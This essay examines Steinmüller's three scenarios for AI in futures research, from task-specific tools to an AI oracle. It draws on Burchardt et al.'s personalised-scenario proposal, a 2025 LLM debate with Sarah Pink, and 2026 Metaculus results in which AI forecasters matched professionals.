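Steinmüller gives his own answer in *The Electronic Pythia*. He thinks progress in AI has revived an old hope that a kind of supercomputer will one day issue precise, objective and reliable predictions. When he wrote, however, futures researchers used AI only for some kinds of horizon scanning and data analysis. He sketches three long-term scenarios in a sentence or two each, without giving probabilities. They differ in how much of the work people hand over to AI.

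### AI for single tasks

In the scenario that Steinmüller calls "incremental progress", researchers use weak AI for specific tasks. This would require very little change, since some teams already worked this way when he wrote.

In horizon scanning, a program can do nearly all the reading, but researchers still have to judge what it finds. Suppose that 100,000 articles contain 50 real early signs of change, and that a program catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other articles. The researchers then have to pick out 45 real signs from about 1,000 false ones, and they never see the other five.

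Those five may well be the ones they most wanted. A program trained on past examples looks for things that resemble them, and the first sign of a wild card may not resemble any of them. In *KI-basierte Vorausschau für nachhaltige transformative Resilienz*, a short study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Burchardt, Büttner and Renn (2023) write more generally that methods that learn from data work less well when conditions change fast or new factors intervene. Researchers therefore mostly combine AI with other approaches.

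The study lists four overlapping uses: trend analysis, risk analysis, support for scenario analysis, and agent-based models, in which the researcher watches what happens when many simulated people or firms follow rules. It's debatable whether a simulation counts as AI. If it does, the first scenario began decades ago, because Steinmüller was simulating farmland on computers around 1980.

### People and AI as a team

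In the second scenario, researchers cooperate with AI systems as "powerful software assistants". Steinmüller does not specify how they would divide the work, but the usual procedure for building scenarios suggests one way. The assistant could propose factors, assess which outcomes are compatible and draft the stories. The researchers would still choose the question, check the assessments, pick the few futures worth presenting and answer to the client.

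This works only if checking the assistant takes less effort than doing the job by hand. If the assistant gets 5 per cent of the 405 judgements in the ten-factor example wrong, there are about 20 errors, and unless they stand out, somebody has to go through all 405 to find them. Wrongly ruling out even one pair of outcomes removes 3⁸ = 6,561 of the 59,049 possible combinations, or one in nine.

Burchardt and colleagues propose a different kind of team, and they start with the audience. Foresight usually addresses experts and decision makers, they argue, while everyone else learns of the resulting measures once they are a done deal. They would like each citizen to receive a personal story about the future, and the process would run as follows:

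1. Experts produce and check general scenarios without relying on AI to predict the future.
2. Mediators such as writers, journalists, futures researchers and political parties turn these into first narratives.
3. Generative AI adapts the narratives to the reader's own circumstances.
4. Readers try out choices in the story and see the consequences.
5. The modellers study how readers behaved and add aspects that they had neglected.

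In one of their examples, a model predicts a city's climate street by street. A resident could find out which trees outside the house are likely to survive, and what might happen to the rent if insuring the building became more expensive.

Unlike Steinmüller's assistant, which helps the researcher, this one mainly helps the reader. The two accounts describe similar limits to AI. Burchardt and colleagues cite a 2022 position paper according to which automatic scenario generation was still far off, because AI systems had trouble with cause and effect and lacked knowledge of the world. This resembles Steinmüller's complaint about common sense. But in June 2023 Burchardt and colleagues added that the rapid progress of the previous months would probably force a correction to this view, and that experts and AI might come to share the work of writing scenarios, which is very similar to Steinmüller's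 second scenario.

Their plan has a weakness that futures researchers like Steinmüller should recognise. A tenant who reads a vivid story about next decade's rent may take it as a forecast, so each reader would need several contrasting stories. Monitoring what people do in their stories would also give the system's operator a record of their worries and perhaps their politics.

A small experiment in 2025 gives some idea of how AI performs as a partner in such work. Three language models, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, discussed a question set by Sarah Pink, a futures researcher at Monash University in Australia. She asked how AI could help people understand life in 2050 and which research methods it would use. In *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, Pink (2025) acknowledged that together the models had produced a vision of the scope and scale of AI's possible contribution,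 but she criticised that vision. In How is AI Changing Science's *LLMs Respond to Sarah Pink’s Reflections on the LLM Discussion*, the organisers gave the models her criticism, asked for counter-arguments and told them to challenge her assumptions.

DeepSeek wrote a rebuttal, "Beyond the Algorithmic Mirror". A scenario team needs someone to criticize its drafts and could use an assistant like that to do it. But since the models were told to disagree, their disagreement is poor evidence that Pink was wrong. The experiment also produced a debate about methods rather than scenarios for 2050.

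### The electronic Pythia

In Steinmüller's third scenario, an AI oracle takes the role of the Pythia, the priestess at Delphi who gave Apollo's answers to people seeking advice. It makes predictions and recommendations from information and procedures "beyond human grasp". People only ask the questions and decide whether to follow the advice. They can't check the reasoning, so they would have to trust the oracle's record.

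Steinmüller holds that this scenario requires general AI, which he doubts because a machine without a body lacks common sense. The future would also have to be precisely predictable, a condition he does not mention in the note. If several futures really are possible, as most of his field believes, even a perfect oracle could offer only probabilities for many questions.

AI systems now produce such probabilities very well. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process. Its forecasts are easier to follow than the Pythia's because a person can read the evidence it collected, though not the calculations inside the model.

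The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and AI systems answer new topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from August 20 that had a bot in first place with about 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

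Metaculus scores each question logarithmically, comparing the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the probabilities the others gave. The Cup adds up the points over a season, which suits a program that forecasts every week.

When only two sides compete on a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. This formula penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose the bots give an event an 80 per cent chance and the professionals give it 60. If the event happens, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it doesn't, they lose 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69.

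Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, used this method to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The table shows the bots' average score in each round of the contest. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50 per cent.

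| Round | Bots' score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Its p-value is 0.935, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 per cent of the time by chance. The teams may still differ in skill, but any real gap is probably far smaller than in mid-2025.

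The tie also depends on choosing the best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, and four professionals finished ahead of every bot in the individual ranking. Still, a machine without a body can now forecast political and economic events about as well as professionals, so this part of the oracle's job does not seem to need whatever a body contributes to common sense.

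### From next month to 2050

Success in these contests does not settle whether AI can build or judge scenarios for decades ahead, partly because contests give feedback much sooner. The autumn 2026 Cup runs from August 28 to January 1, so developers find out within months where their system went wrong and can fix it. A scenario for 2050 can't be fully checked until 2050. Researchers could test a system on the past instead, for example by asking for scenarios of 2020 as seen from 1990, but current models have been trained on texts that describe what happened. Researchers would have to train a model only on texts from before 1990, and it would probably be much weaker.

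A scenario team also has to work out for itself which questions matter, whereas forecasters in a contest are given theirs. A forecaster could give an excellent probability estimate for every question in the contest without noticing that the most important one was missing.

Scenarios are also largely conditional. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. The first kind on his list is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score that forecast. Most of a set of eight scenarios cannot be scored either, because history will follow at most one of them closely.

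The contests also reward a different way of working from the one wild cards require. If an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening, a good forecaster says 2 per cent and moves on, whereas a researcher who works with wild cards would start studying the event at that point. A system tuned only to score well is not rewarded for spending more time on it.

None of this shows that AI would be bad at the work, and human scenario-builders have no scored record over thirty years either. Some forecasting skill should carry over to building scenarios, because judging whether an export boom could survive a collapse in trade is close to making a conditional forecast. Researchers can test conditional forecasts over short periods, at least when the condition comes true. If AI does well on those tests, the case for Steinmüller's second scenario will be much stronger. The third scenario would need more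 evidence, because its oracle also recommends what to do, and a recommendation depends on what people want as well as on what is likely.

### What clients believe

Steinmüller ends his note by saying he expects future clients and audiences to demand heavy use of AI. In that case, he argues, it will not really matter what the tools can do, only what the audience believes they can do. He has done many projects for large companies, so he has plenty of experience with what clients ask for. He also has a stake as the scientific director of a firm that sells foresight.

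Clients who commission scenarios for 2050 have to judge them long before they can know whether they were any good, so they rely on other signs. A consultancy's claim that it used AI may suggest to them that a study is objective and up to date. If enough clients think so, a consultancy that works without AI will lose contracts to one that uses it, even if their reports are equally good. A firm could then sell the modest tools of the first scenario as if they were the Pythia.

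There are signs of such a market. Pink (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Futures Turn*, describes a trade in knowledge about the future in which promises of faster, scaled-up AI foresight are increasingly common. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Alexander believes him, but those bets pay out quickly, and a client would be wrong to take the result as a reason to trust the same system's forecasts about Germany in 2050.

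Steinmüller overstates the point for forecasts. A client can look up an AI forecaster's scores and will know within a season if it is bad. Scenarios have no such record, so belief has much more influence. A sceptical client could still commission two versions of a study, one with AI and one without, and have outside experts check the facts and causal claims in both without knowing which is which.
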